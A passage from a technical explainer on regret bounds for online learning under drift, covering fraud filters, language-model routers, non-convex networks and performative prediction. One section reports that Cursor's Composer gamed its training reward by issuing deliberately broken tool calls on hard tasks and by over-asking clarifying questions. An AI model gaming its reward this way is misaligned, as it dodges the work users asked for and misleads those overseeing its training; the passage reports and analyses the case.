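The formula with $\ln N$ is useless for an infinite class, even a very simple one. An example is the class of all filters that flag payments above some threshold amount. An opponent can set each new payment halfway between the largest honest amount and the smallest fraudulent amount so far, then toss a coin to decide whether it is honest or fraudulent. The learner is wrong half the time on average, but some threshold fits every payment so far because the fraudulent amounts are always above the honest ones. The learner's expected regret is therefore $T/2$.

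(Real payments come in whole cents. For amounts up to €10,000 there are only a million thresholds, and the opponent runs out of room after about 20 halvings.)

Infinite classes become learnable when the inputs are less adversarial. *Online Learning in Dynamically Changing Environments* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2023) assumes that each input comes from one of at most $K$ distributions. The learner doesn't know these distributions, and they can alternate in any order. The correct answers can still be arbitrary. The paper measures the size of the class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which its models can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold flags a payment of €10 and passes one of €20.

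If $K$ isn't too large, regret against the best fixed model is at most of order

$$\sqrt{K\,T\,d\,\log T}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, and no algorithm can do better in general by more than about a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. The learner groups together all models that have agreed on every past input and keeps one representative of each group. There are finitely many groups, so an ordinary expert algorithm can weight the representatives. If a model and its representative later disagree on too many inputs, the learner forms new groups.

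The timing of the regrouping has to depend on the data. Suppose the bank has seen only domestic payments, and two filters differ only on foreign ones. The learner keeps just one of the two filters. If all later payments are foreign, that filter may be wrong about every one, while the discarded one would have been right. Wu and colleagues use a similar example to show that regrouping on a fixed schedule can cause regret of $T/2$.

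With constants set to one, the formula gives a regret bound of about 960 for 10,000 rounds, a VC dimension of 10 and one input distribution. With four distributions, the bound is about 1,920. Over the same 10,000 rounds, it becomes vacuous at a VC dimension of about 1,090 even if the inputs never change, and large neural networks have VC dimensions far above that. The comparator is also fixed, so the theorem covers drift in the inputs but not cases where the threshold should change.

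Wu and colleagues left open whether similar results hold for general classes when the input distribution can change in every round. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, proves that they do if no type of input ever becomes more than $1/\sigma$ times as common as it is in some fixed mix, which the learner needn't know. The regret is of order $\sqrt{dT/\sigma}$ up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 10$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, but the theorem multiplies it by $(\ln T)^{5/2}$, about 257, so the bound exceeds the number of rounds and guarantees nothing.

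*Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm for this setting that runs on ordinary training. The algorithm retrains on all past data once per round, with a random bonus or penalty attached to the model's answer on each past input. This noise stops a single new label from drastically changing the chosen model. The regret bound is larger than Blanchard's by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. The algorithm makes rich classes more practical, provided that training finds the best model in the class.

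### When the recorded loss is only a proxy

So far the loss has been the number of wrong decisions. Deployed systems usually record something easier to observe, such as disputes, clicks or accepted suggestions, and the regret bound then applies to that quantity. If $f_t$ is the recorded loss and $c_t$ the cost that actually matters, the learner's excess cost over the comparator is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[c_t(w_t) - c_t(u_t)\big] = \text{regret in } f \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[(c_t - f_t)(w_t) - (c_t - f_t)(u_t)\big]$$

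If the recorded loss is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the last sum is at most $2\epsilon T$. With an error of up to 0.05 per payment, that bound is 1,000 units over 10,000 payments, which is far more than the regret itself and doesn't shrink with more learning.

Reducing recorded loss may even increase the amount of fraud that gets through. Suppose the bank counts a missed fraud only when a cardholder disputes it, and cardholders overlook small charges. Filter A misses 100 frauds that cardholders dispute and 500 that they overlook. Filter B misses 300 that they dispute and 100 that they overlook. B misses fewer frauds in total, 400 against 600, but A has the lower recorded loss, 100 against 300. A learner that shifts from behaving like B to behaving like A therefore improves its recorded loss while letting through more fraud.

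Cursor's edit predictor has a simple proxy of this kind. Jain describes a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$ on average, so the model should show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. On the same number of requests, that implies about as many accepted suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) with fewer interruptions. Under the simplified reward, a suggestion still earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and deletes it a minute later.

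### What Cursor's Composer learned from its users

Composer is Cursor's coding model, which edits files and runs commands for a programmer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on the reactions of real users. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version.
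2. It converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward.
4. It runs the new version on test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

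In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the company reports these changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error, and it claims no regret bound.

Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward during training. One involved *tool calls*, which are commands that, for example, read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by issuing broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor describes these broken calls as deliberate. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Attempting a task with a 20% chance of success is then worth −0.6 on average,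 while a broken call is worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call now earns −1, attempting the task is the better choice.

The other flaw was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions, and the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

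A regret bound on the recorded reward would not have prevented either problem. While Cursor was discarding invalid calls, a policy that made invalid calls on every hard task scored better than one that attempted those tasks and often failed. If the comparison class included the first policy, a learner with low regret would have had to match its score.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each exploit works like a bug report. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but in both cases it didn't. An exploit is also only useful as a bug report if somebody notices it. A falling edit rate is easy to see on a chart, but an exploit that doesn't affect any monitored figure could persist through many five-hour cycles.

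A better proxy may also take longer to observe. Composer's users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work on longer tasks and receive feedback less often, but on the complete result instead of a single edit. This should bring the recorded loss closer to what users care about, but also lengthen the delay.

### A trusted fallback

A relative guarantee becomes much more useful if the class contains an option whose loss has a known limit, because the learner's loss then has an absolute limit too. Suppose the bank could phone the cardholder before approving any unusual payment, and that this policy loses at most 0.12 per payment on average, including the cost of the calls, whatever tactic the fraudsters use. If the bank adds this policy to the two detectors, the regret bound for three experts is 74, and the learner's total loss over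 10,000 payments is at most 1,200 + 74 = 1,274.

The same applies to a router that chooses among language models. It can't answer correctly when every model is wrong, but it can do nearly as well as a human reviewer if "ask a reviewer" is one of its options.

However, the fallback has to remain reliable after the shift. Both detectors looked trustworthy before it, when they were wrong only 10% of the time. Phoning cardholders is more likely to stay reliable because it doesn't depend on what fraudulent payments used to look like, although it would fail if thieves learned to take over phone numbers.

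Some algorithms have a tighter regret bound against a chosen fallback than against the rest of the class. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) presents COMPASS-Hedge, which at first stays close to the fallback and moves away as evidence accumulates that another option is better. Its regret is of order $\log^2 T$ against the fallback and $\sqrt{T \log N}\,\log^2 T$ against the best fixed expert.

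The gain is small over short horizons. With constants set to one, $\ln^2 T$ is 85 at 10,000 rounds, compared with 107 for the ordinary bound with ten experts. At a million rounds, the figures are 191 and 1,073. The protection also weakens the guarantee on regret against the best expert. With ten experts, the formula for that regret is vacuous at 10,000 rounds and gives about 0.29 per round at a million.

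COMPASS-Hedge needs full feedback. Hu and colleagues suggest a stock index as one fallback, and full feedback is realistic there because the index's returns are public whether or not one invests in it. They also suggest a standard medical protocol, but if a patient receives a different treatment, nobody observes how that patient would have fared under the protocol.

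## Which parts of a deployed AI system do the theorems cover?

A regret bound applies to the part of a system that keeps updating. In many deployed AI systems that part is small, and in some it doesn't exist.

| What changes after release | Examples | What a regret bound could be about |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A language model with fixed weights | Nothing, because there is no learner |
| A thin layer over frozen models | A router that picks a model for each request, a step that recalibrates a clinical risk model, the weights of an ensemble | How well the layer chooses among the frozen models or corrects them |
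| The whole network | Cursor's Composer | The model's own outputs, but the standard proofs don't apply |

One can still calculate a frozen model's regret afterwards, but no theorem limits it. If a frozen fraud filter's error rate rises from 10% to 40%, its regret against a model that stays at 10% grows by an average of 0.3 per payment for as long as the filter runs. Companies do replace frozen models, so one could treat the company as the learner and each release as a round. With four releases a year, even if the losses were convex and the best model never changed, the gradient descent bound (with $D = G = 1$) would allow an average regret of 0.5 per round in the first year.

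### Why the standard proof fails for whole networks

The proof of the gradient descent bound needs convex losses because the slope of a convex loss at the learner's position limits how much better any other choice can be. This limit can fail if the loss has two valleys, such as one at $w = 0.2$ with a loss of 0.3 and one at $w = 0.8$ with a loss of 0. The slope is zero at the bottom of the shallower valley, so a learner there stays there. Its regret is 0.3 in every round, or 3,000 after 10,000 rounds, even without any drift, while the convex argument would give a regret of zero.

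Even a tiny neural network can have a non-convex loss. Take a network that adds the outputs of two units, each of which multiplies the input $x$ by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With weights 1 and −1, the network computes the absolute value $|x|$. Weights of −1 and 1 give the same function, because the order of the units doesn't matter. At the midpoint between these settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. If $|x|$ is the correct answer, both settings have zero loss but the midpoint doesn't, which is impossible for a convex loss. The example also shows why Ader's method doesn't carry over to networks, since Ader plays a weighted average of its copies' choices and averaging two good networks can produce a bad one.

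Computation is another obstacle, as Xu and Zhang point out in *Online Non-convex Learning in Dynamic Environments*. If the loss is the same in every round, a learner whose average regret goes to zero must find choices that are close to the best. A fast low-regret algorithm for all non-convex losses could therefore minimise any of them quickly. Minimising an arbitrary non-convex loss is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

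Convex methods can still update the last layer of a network if that layer is linear and the rest stays frozen, as *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* notes. The regret guarantee then covers only the last layer, and the benchmark is the best last layer for the frozen part. If the frozen part discards the detail that reveals a new fraud tactic, even the best last layer will miss the tactic.

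### Measuring regret by the slope

Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, change the definition of regret for non-convex losses. They add up the squared slope at the learner's position:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla f_t(w_t) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the average loss under the distribution of round $t$. Without noise, a small enough step downhill lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the squared slope. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the learner can't keep encountering steep slopes unless drift or noise pushes the loss back up. With a well-chosen constant step size, the bound is of order $\sqrt{T(1+V_T)}$, so the average squared slope goes to zero if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

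Fahrbach and colleagues acknowledge that this measure doesn't distinguish local from global minima. The learner in the shallow valley has zero regret by this measure, although it loses 0.3 per round. The bank would be assured that small adjustments to its network wouldn't help much on average, but it would have no guaranteed limit on how many frauds the network misses.

Their neural network experiment doesn't test the bound, because they trained a small network with Adam, a standard training algorithm, instead of using the step sizes from their theorem, and they measured regret by the loss. The data was a simulated stream of cells from mouse pancreases in which the mix of four cell types changed three times over 600 batches. An initial learning rate of 0.01 gave the lowest regret. At 0.03 the network got stuck in local minima, and at 0.1 training diverged. Resetting Adam at every change reduced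 regret, but an operator can do this only if they know when the changes happen.

### Assuming that training finds the best network

Another approach keeps the ordinary definition of regret and assumes that an *offline optimisation oracle* solves the computational problem. This oracle is a procedure that takes the losses from past rounds and returns a choice with nearly the lowest total, however many valleys there are. In each round, a method called follow the perturbed leader adds a random perturbation to the total past loss and plays whatever the oracle returns. Without the randomness, an opponent could predict every choice and give it a high loss. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) proves that this method has static regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, the same as for convex losses.

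Xu and Zhang adapt this method to changing environments by restarting it periodically. The restarted method has dynamic regret of order $T^{2/3}(1+V_T)^{1/3}$, which matches the result of Besbes and colleagues for convex losses. If $V_T$ is unknown, they run copies of the method that restart at different intervals. They can't average the copies, so in each round they pick one at random, favouring those with low past losses.

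The oracle has to be extremely accurate. With 10,000 rounds and $V_T = 2$, the method restarts about every 290 rounds. If the oracle's total loss since the last restart exceeds the lowest possible total by $\alpha$, the bound on average regret grows by about $2\alpha$. An error of 0.01 per round over 290 rounds makes $\alpha$ about 2.9, which makes the bound vacuous. Xu and Zhang defend the assumption by arguing that simple methods such as stochastic gradient descent can quickly find approximate global optima. But for the error to add only 0.02 to the bound, the trained network's loss would have to be within about 0.00003 per round of the best network's.

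The constants are an even bigger problem. The bound on average regret in this example is about 15 for a model with one parameter, when the slope and the range of choices are at most 1. The bound's main term grows like $d^{3/2}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so that term is a billion times larger for a network with a million parameters. The theorem shows how regret grows with the horizon, but it gives no usable bound for a real network.

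### Choosing among copies trained on different periods

In a changing environment, a network's performance also depends on how much past data it trains on. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that trains on all past data with one that starts afresh at every change. The fresh network makes extra errors while it learns, but old data can leave a lasting bias. Suppose a fresh filter makes 50 extra errors before it catches up, and the bias from old data causes 0.02 extra errors per payment. Starting afresh is then better if the fraudsters keep their new tactic for more than 2,500 payments. Lanzillota and colleagues assume that training converges and that the times of the changes are known.

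*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* presents a wrapper, AWE (Accuracy Weighted Ensemble), that doesn't need to know when changes happen. It works with any network and any method of updating it:

1. AWE runs copies of the network on overlapping time intervals of different lengths. Each copy trains only on data from its own interval and retires when the interval ends. The number of active copies grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and 1,000 rounds need at most about 20.
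2. In each round, the system predicts the answers for a batch of cases and then receives all the correct answers. AWE trains the active copies on some of these cases and holds back the rest.
3. AWE estimates how accurate each copy is now by testing it on the held-back cases. It starts with the latest round and keeps doubling the test period as long as the copy's accuracy stays about the same. A large difference suggests that the data have changed, so AWE stops there.
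4. AWE combines the copies' outputs, giving more weight to copies with higher estimated accuracy. It uses this ensemble in the next round unless the best single copy has an equal or higher estimate.

If the data have been stable for $r$ rounds, at least one active copy has trained on at least a quarter of the data from that period and on no earlier data. With $m$ held-back cases per round, the accuracy of AWE's choice is within order $1/\sqrt{mr}$ of that of the best available copy or ensemble. For 50 held-back cases per round and eight stable rounds, that is 0.05 before constants and logarithms. The proof covers two-class problems.

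This guarantee compares AWE with its own copies. The gap between the best copy and the best possible network is a separate term in the regret bound, and the theorem doesn't limit it. If all the copies are stuck in poor local minima, this term can grow in proportion to $T$. It would be small under the oracle assumption that every copy is the best network for its training data.

The experiments used three datasets from Wild-Time, a benchmark of data that changed naturally over the years. They are FMoW (satellite images), Huffpost (news headlines) and arXiv (research papers). Each figure below is the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, from adding a wrapper to an existing method of updating the network. The ranges cover five such methods.

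| Dataset | AWE | SAOL, an earlier wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW | +0.55 to +3.24 | −6.16 to −2.98 |
| Huffpost | +0.70 to +1.10 | −0.70 to +0.71 |
| arXiv | +0.13 to +1.67 | −3.97 to −1.16 |

AWE improved average accuracy in all 15 combinations, usually by at most two points. SAOL reduced it in 12 of them, although SAOL also has a regret guarantee. One likely reason is how SAOL schedules its copies. In a ten-round example, the data change after the first round. By the start of round 9, seven rounds of data have come from the new distribution, but every active SAOL copy started in round 8 or later and has seen at most one of those rounds.

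### Routing among language models

A router sends each request to one of several language models. The router needs only a score for each answer, so the models' non-convex losses don't matter. But it receives bandit feedback, since it gets only the chosen model's answer, and providers can change a model's quality or price at any time.

A router that averages all past scores reacts slowly to such changes. If a model scored 0.9 on 10,000 requests and then drops to 0.6, its average is still 0.87 after another 1,000 requests. A *sliding window* fixes this by counting only the last $W$ requests. *Discounting* instead shrinks the weight of every old score a little with each new request. With a discount factor of 0.997, a score keeps 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000.

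The router also has to keep testing models that used to do badly. A standard rule, which *Ballad* (2026) uses to route among language models in an automated search for heuristics, is to pick the model with the highest value of

$$\text{average score in the window} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log \min(t, W)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the router chose that model within the window and $\beta$ controls how much it explores. Suppose $W = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.5$. Model A has averaged 0.80 on 900 requests and model B 0.75 on 100. Their values are 0.84 and 0.88, so B gets the next request because its score is less certain. A model with no requests in the window has an infinite value, which forces the router to try it again.

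For ordinary bandit problems, forgetting old data with either a window or a discount factor gives dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{ST}$ when the environment changes $S$ times in $T$ rounds. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) points out that this requires matching the window or discount factor to the rate of change, which is unknown in advance.

#### ParetoBandit

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) adds a budget. The router represents each prompt as 26 numbers and uses them to predict each model's score, discounting old results by a factor of 0.997. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score and subtracts a penalty for cost. The penalty rises when recent spending exceeds the budget and falls when spending is below it.

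The test replayed 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks. Taberner-Miller had collected answers from three models beforehand, and another language model, DeepSeek-R1, had graded them. She simulated the drift by altering prices or scores in the middle third of the prompt stream.

| Model | Cost per request | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
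| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

When Gemini became almost free, the router used it more, and the average score rose by 0.071 under the tightest budget. After the old price returned, average spending was between 0.95 and 1.04 times the limit. A version with discounting but no budget control spent 5.5 times the tightest limit in this last phase.

The router had more trouble when Mistral's scores fell to 0.75 without any change in price. Under a medium budget, it still sent Mistral 50% of requests, down from 71%, even though Mistral now scored below the much cheaper Llama on average. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and the router's average score was 0.863, compared with 0.885 before the drop.

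ParetoBandit has no regret bound. Taberner-Miller explains that several features of its budget control, including cost smoothing and the hard price limit, invalidate the standard proofs. Tuning the router only for stable conditions favoured a discount factor with no forgetting, so she also tuned it on a simulated model failure. A real service may face failures of a different size or frequency.

#### A router with a proof

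Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, do prove a regret bound. Their router uses a sliding window, and it gets around bandit feedback by auditing a random share $\rho$ of prompts, which means running them on every model. If only $s$ features of a prompt matter, the regret is of order

$$W + T\sqrt{\frac{s}{\rho W}} + W V_T + \sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithmic factors. A longer window reduces the sampling error in the second term but increases the harm from outdated data in the third. The benchmark knows every model's current expected quality and cost, but it has to stay within the same budget rate on every request. A policy that saved money on quiet days for busy ones could do better than this benchmark.

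For 10 million requests, seven relevant features, $V_T = 5$ and audits of 1% of prompts, the best window is about 140,000 requests. The regret bound is about 0.16 per request on scores between 0 and 1, with constants set to one and logarithms left out. Auditing 10% of prompts lowers the bound to about 0.07. Choosing the best window still requires knowing $V_T$.

Lee and Wong tested the router only on synthetic data. They used formulas to generate scores for four imaginary models on 4,800 requests, with two abrupt changes. The table compares each router's total score with that of a policy that knew the models' current average scores and costs.

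| Router | Share of the informed policy's total score |
|---|---|
| Sliding window of 700 requests | 97.6% |
| All past audits | 97.6% |
| Frozen after 400 requests | 96.9% |

Updating helped slightly, but forgetting old data made no clear difference. The sliding-window router fell short of the informed policy by about 0.018 per request. With constants set to one, the formula would allow a shortfall of 0.35 even without the drift term, so the theorem doesn't explain the good result. The proof also requires prediction errors smaller than a quarter of the lowest model cost, roughly 0.03 here, but by the formula the sampling error alone is 0.19.

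After the initial phase, the audits also added an average of 0.84 model answers per request, because the router audited 28% of prompts and each audit needs answers from three additional models. The theorem does not count these extra answers in its budget.

### What a router's guarantee leaves out

Even a strong version of this bound would cover only the choice of model, by limiting how much worse the router's scores can be than the benchmark's. If every available model gives the same wrong answer about the maximum safe dose of a medicine, the router has no regret in quality on that request. The bound also doesn't cover the chosen model's actions, such as running a command that deletes a customer's files.

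The scores may not reflect such harm at all. In ParetoBandit, reasoning makes up 40% of the score, and following instructions and communicating well make up 30% each. If a user asks for help with a scam, a model that complies could score higher than one that refuses, and a router with low regret would then learn to choose the model that complies.

Lee and Wong recommend keeping strict safety rules outside the router's optimisation and removing unsuitable models before the router compares scores. For example, an operator could bar a model from medical questions until someone has validated it for that use. The validation then has to provide the evidence that a permitted model answers those questions safely, because the router's regret bound provides none.

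## What if the system causes the drift itself?

Suppose a bank chooses between two settings for its fraud filter, A and B, in every round. The loss in the first round is 0 under either setting. If the bank starts with A, a gang of fraudsters finds a way in and stays, and the loss is 1 in every later round, whichever setting the bank uses. If it starts with B, the gang goes elsewhere and never comes back, and the loss is 0 in every later round.

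A bank that starts with A has a total loss of $T-1$ but an ordinary regret of zero, because switching settings in any later round would not have changed that round's loss. The bank could have avoided all of this loss by starting with B. Ordinary regret doesn't include this avoidable loss because it evaluates the benchmark on the losses that resulted from starting with A.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure. They write the loss in round $t$ as a function of every choice so far, $f_t(w_1, \dots, w_t)$, and define *policy regret* as

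$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_1, \dots, w_t) \;-\; \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u, \dots, u)$$

Policy regret compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have incurred if it had chosen $u$ from the start and the world had reacted to that. Ordinary regret instead uses $f_t(w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, u)$ as the benchmark's loss, which is the loss from choosing $u$ in round $t$ when the world has reacted to the learner's actual earlier choices. The bank that started with A has a policy regret of $T-1$. The two measures are equal if losses don't depend on earlier choices.

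No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general, and the two settings are enough to prove this. Before round 1, the learner can't know which setting attracts the gang. Whatever probabilities it assigns to A and B, it may choose the harmful setting with probability at least 1/2, so its expected policy regret can be at least $(T-1)/2$. Full feedback wouldn't help, because the choice that matters is in round 1, before any feedback arrives.

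*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) shows that in some environments, a learner with low ordinary regret must have high policy regret, and vice versa. Suppose a bank decides every month whether to refund doubtful claims generously. Generosity costs 0.5 this month and brings in 1 next month through customer loyalty, so a bank that is always generous gains 0.5 per month. But in any single month, refusing looks better by 0.5, because the bank receives the income from last month's generosity either way. A bank with almost no ordinary regret must therefore refuse almost always, which earns it almost nothing and gives it a policy regret of about 0.5 per month. The always generous bank has no policy regret but has an ordinary regret of 0.5 per month.

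### Worlds with a short memory

Policy regret becomes manageable if the world forgets. Suppose each loss depends only on the current choice and the $m$ choices before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari then turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret:

1. The ordinary algorithm picks an option, and the learner sticks with it for a batch of $\tau$ rounds.
2. The learner reports the average loss of the batch to the algorithm as if it were the loss of a single round.
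3. The algorithm updates and picks an option for the next batch.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the world reacts as it would if the learner had always chosen the current option, so only those $m$ rounds give a misleading picture. If the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

Longer batches reduce the second term, but they leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For a standard algorithm such as EXP3, whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{J}$, the best batch length gives a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues report that Dekel and others later proved a matching lower bound for bandit feedback.

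With two options and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 0.19 per round for a memory of one round and 0.41 for a memory of ten. As with delay, the result depends on the memory as a share of the horizon. If fraudsters react to what the bank did over the past day, the bound for the first year is 0.58, regardless of how many payments the bank screens. If they react to the past week, the best batch length is about 18 days and the bound is 1.1, which is too large to guarantee anything.

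The method also works against benchmarks that switch. With two options, five switches and a memory of one round, the main term of the regret bound is 0.82 per round at 10,000 rounds and 0.20 at a million.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) recovers regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ under stronger assumptions about the opponent, who must react to the learner's last $m$ policies by a fixed rule and react similarly to similar policies. The learner estimates this rule along with the rest of the environment. It runs the best policy under the most favourable model still consistent with the data, and drops that policy as soon as new data refute the model. The theorem therefore covers fraudsters only if the way they respond to the filter never changes.

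An opponent that is also learning may never completely stop reacting to the learner's early choices. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that ordinary low-regret algorithms also have low policy regret against such opponents, provided that both sides adjust gradually. However, the benchmark in this result changes the learner's choices only in the last $m$ rounds. For standard algorithms, $m$ must be well below $\sqrt{T}$, which means well under 100 when $T$, the total number of rounds, is 10,000. If fraudsters need thousands of rounds to adapt to a new filter, the comparison leaves out most of their reaction.

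### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative prediction* is a setting in which deploying a model changes the data it will meet. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced it with a simplification: the data depend only on the model now in use. Each model $\theta$ then has its own data distribution, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. (Hospitals face the same problem when a prediction leads to treatment that changes the outcome.)

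Suppose a lender sets interest rates according to predicted risk and has two models for a group of borrowers. One predicts that 20% will default, so the lender charges a high rate, and 20% do default because the repayments are large. The other predicts 10%, so the lender charges less, and 10% default. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment.

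| Model in use | Resulting default rate | Average loss of the 20% model on these data | Average loss of the 10% model on these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 |

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. Both of the lender's models are stable. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data it would produce. Only the 10% model is optimal, because its loss is 0.09 and the other model's is 0.16.

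A lender that always uses the 20% model has no ordinary regret, because the other model would have done slightly worse on the defaults that actually occurred. Its policy regret is 0.07 per loan, or 700 over 10,000 loans. The lender won't discover the mistake by retraining on its own data. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

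To find the optimal model, the lender has to anticipate how borrowers will respond. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) relates this to Stackelberg games in economics, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the others then choose theirs.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can even be the worst one available. Suppose a music service decides how strongly to promote a new genre, on a scale from 0 to 1. Promotion at strength $\theta$ costs $\theta^2/2$ and earns $z\theta$, where $z$ is the listeners' interest. Interest depends on promotion, with $z = 0.9\,\theta$, so full promotion ($\theta = 1$) earns a net $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ per round.

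Suppose the service retrains after every round and treats the interest it has measured as fixed. The best strength for an interest of $z$ is then $\theta = z$. Starting from full promotion, the service measures an interest of 0.9 and reduces promotion to 0.9, then measures 0.81 and reduces it again. After ten retrainings, the strength is 0.35 and the gain is 0.05. The process converges to zero promotion, which is the only stable choice and the least profitable one. At that point nobody is interested in the genre, so the service concludes from its data that promoting it would lose money.

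Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and people respond weakly enough. They also proved that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, and how close depends on how strongly people respond. In the music example, the stable and optimal choices are at opposite ends of the scale.

### Drift from both sides

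Most deployed systems face both kinds of drift. Fraudsters respond to the filter, but honest customers also change their habits for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data in round $t$ as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

A share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an outside source $P_t$, which can drift but doesn't respond to the model. The rest responds to the model in use. Because $P_t$ can drift, the stable model can change every round. Lee and Zrnic measure the learner's regret against this sequence of stable models, judging each model on the data it would produce.

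Their main result concerns plain retraining, which in each round switches to the best model for the latest data. It depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\epsilon$ limits how far the responsive part of the data moves when the model moves by 1.
- $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move by 1.
- $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so the best model moves by at most $\beta/\mu$ when the data move by 1.

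If the model is at a distance $e_t$ from the current stable model, the responsive data are off by at most $\epsilon e_t$. They make up only a share $1-\alpha_t$ of the mixture, so after retraining the distance is at most $\gamma e_t$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{(1-\alpha_{\min})\,\epsilon\beta}{\mu}$$

and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest outside share in any round. Then the stable model itself moves by some distance $\Delta_t$, so $e_{t+1} \le \gamma e_t + \Delta_t$. If $\gamma$ is below 1, each error shrinks geometrically, and adding up all rounds gives

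$$\text{regret against the stable models} \;\le\; \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\Big(e_1 + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Delta_t\Big)$$

where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the model once people's reactions count too. The sum is the path length of the stable models.

With $\mu = \beta = 1$ and a sensitivity of 0.9, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 10 if all the data respond to the model. If at least half the data come from outside in every round, the factor drops to about 1.8, because those data don't respond to the model. With a sensitivity of 1.5, the theorem applies only if more than a third of the data come from outside.

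But outside data also make the stable model move. If the outside share is constant, Lee and Zrnic's bound on this movement is $\alpha\beta/(\mu - \beta(1-\alpha)\epsilon)$ times the movement of $P_t$. Multiplying this factor by $1/(1-\gamma)$ gives the amount the regret bound grows when the outside data move by 1 in total. The table uses $\mu = \beta = L = 1$ and a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Outside share of the data | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Movement of the stable model when the outside data move by 1 (at most) | Resulting increase in the regret bound |
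|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 0.53 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 0.91 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In this example, the bound is most sensitive to outside drift when about 11% of the data come from outside. A bank whose data are mostly responsive may therefore have a weaker guarantee than one whose data are entirely responsive or entirely from outside.

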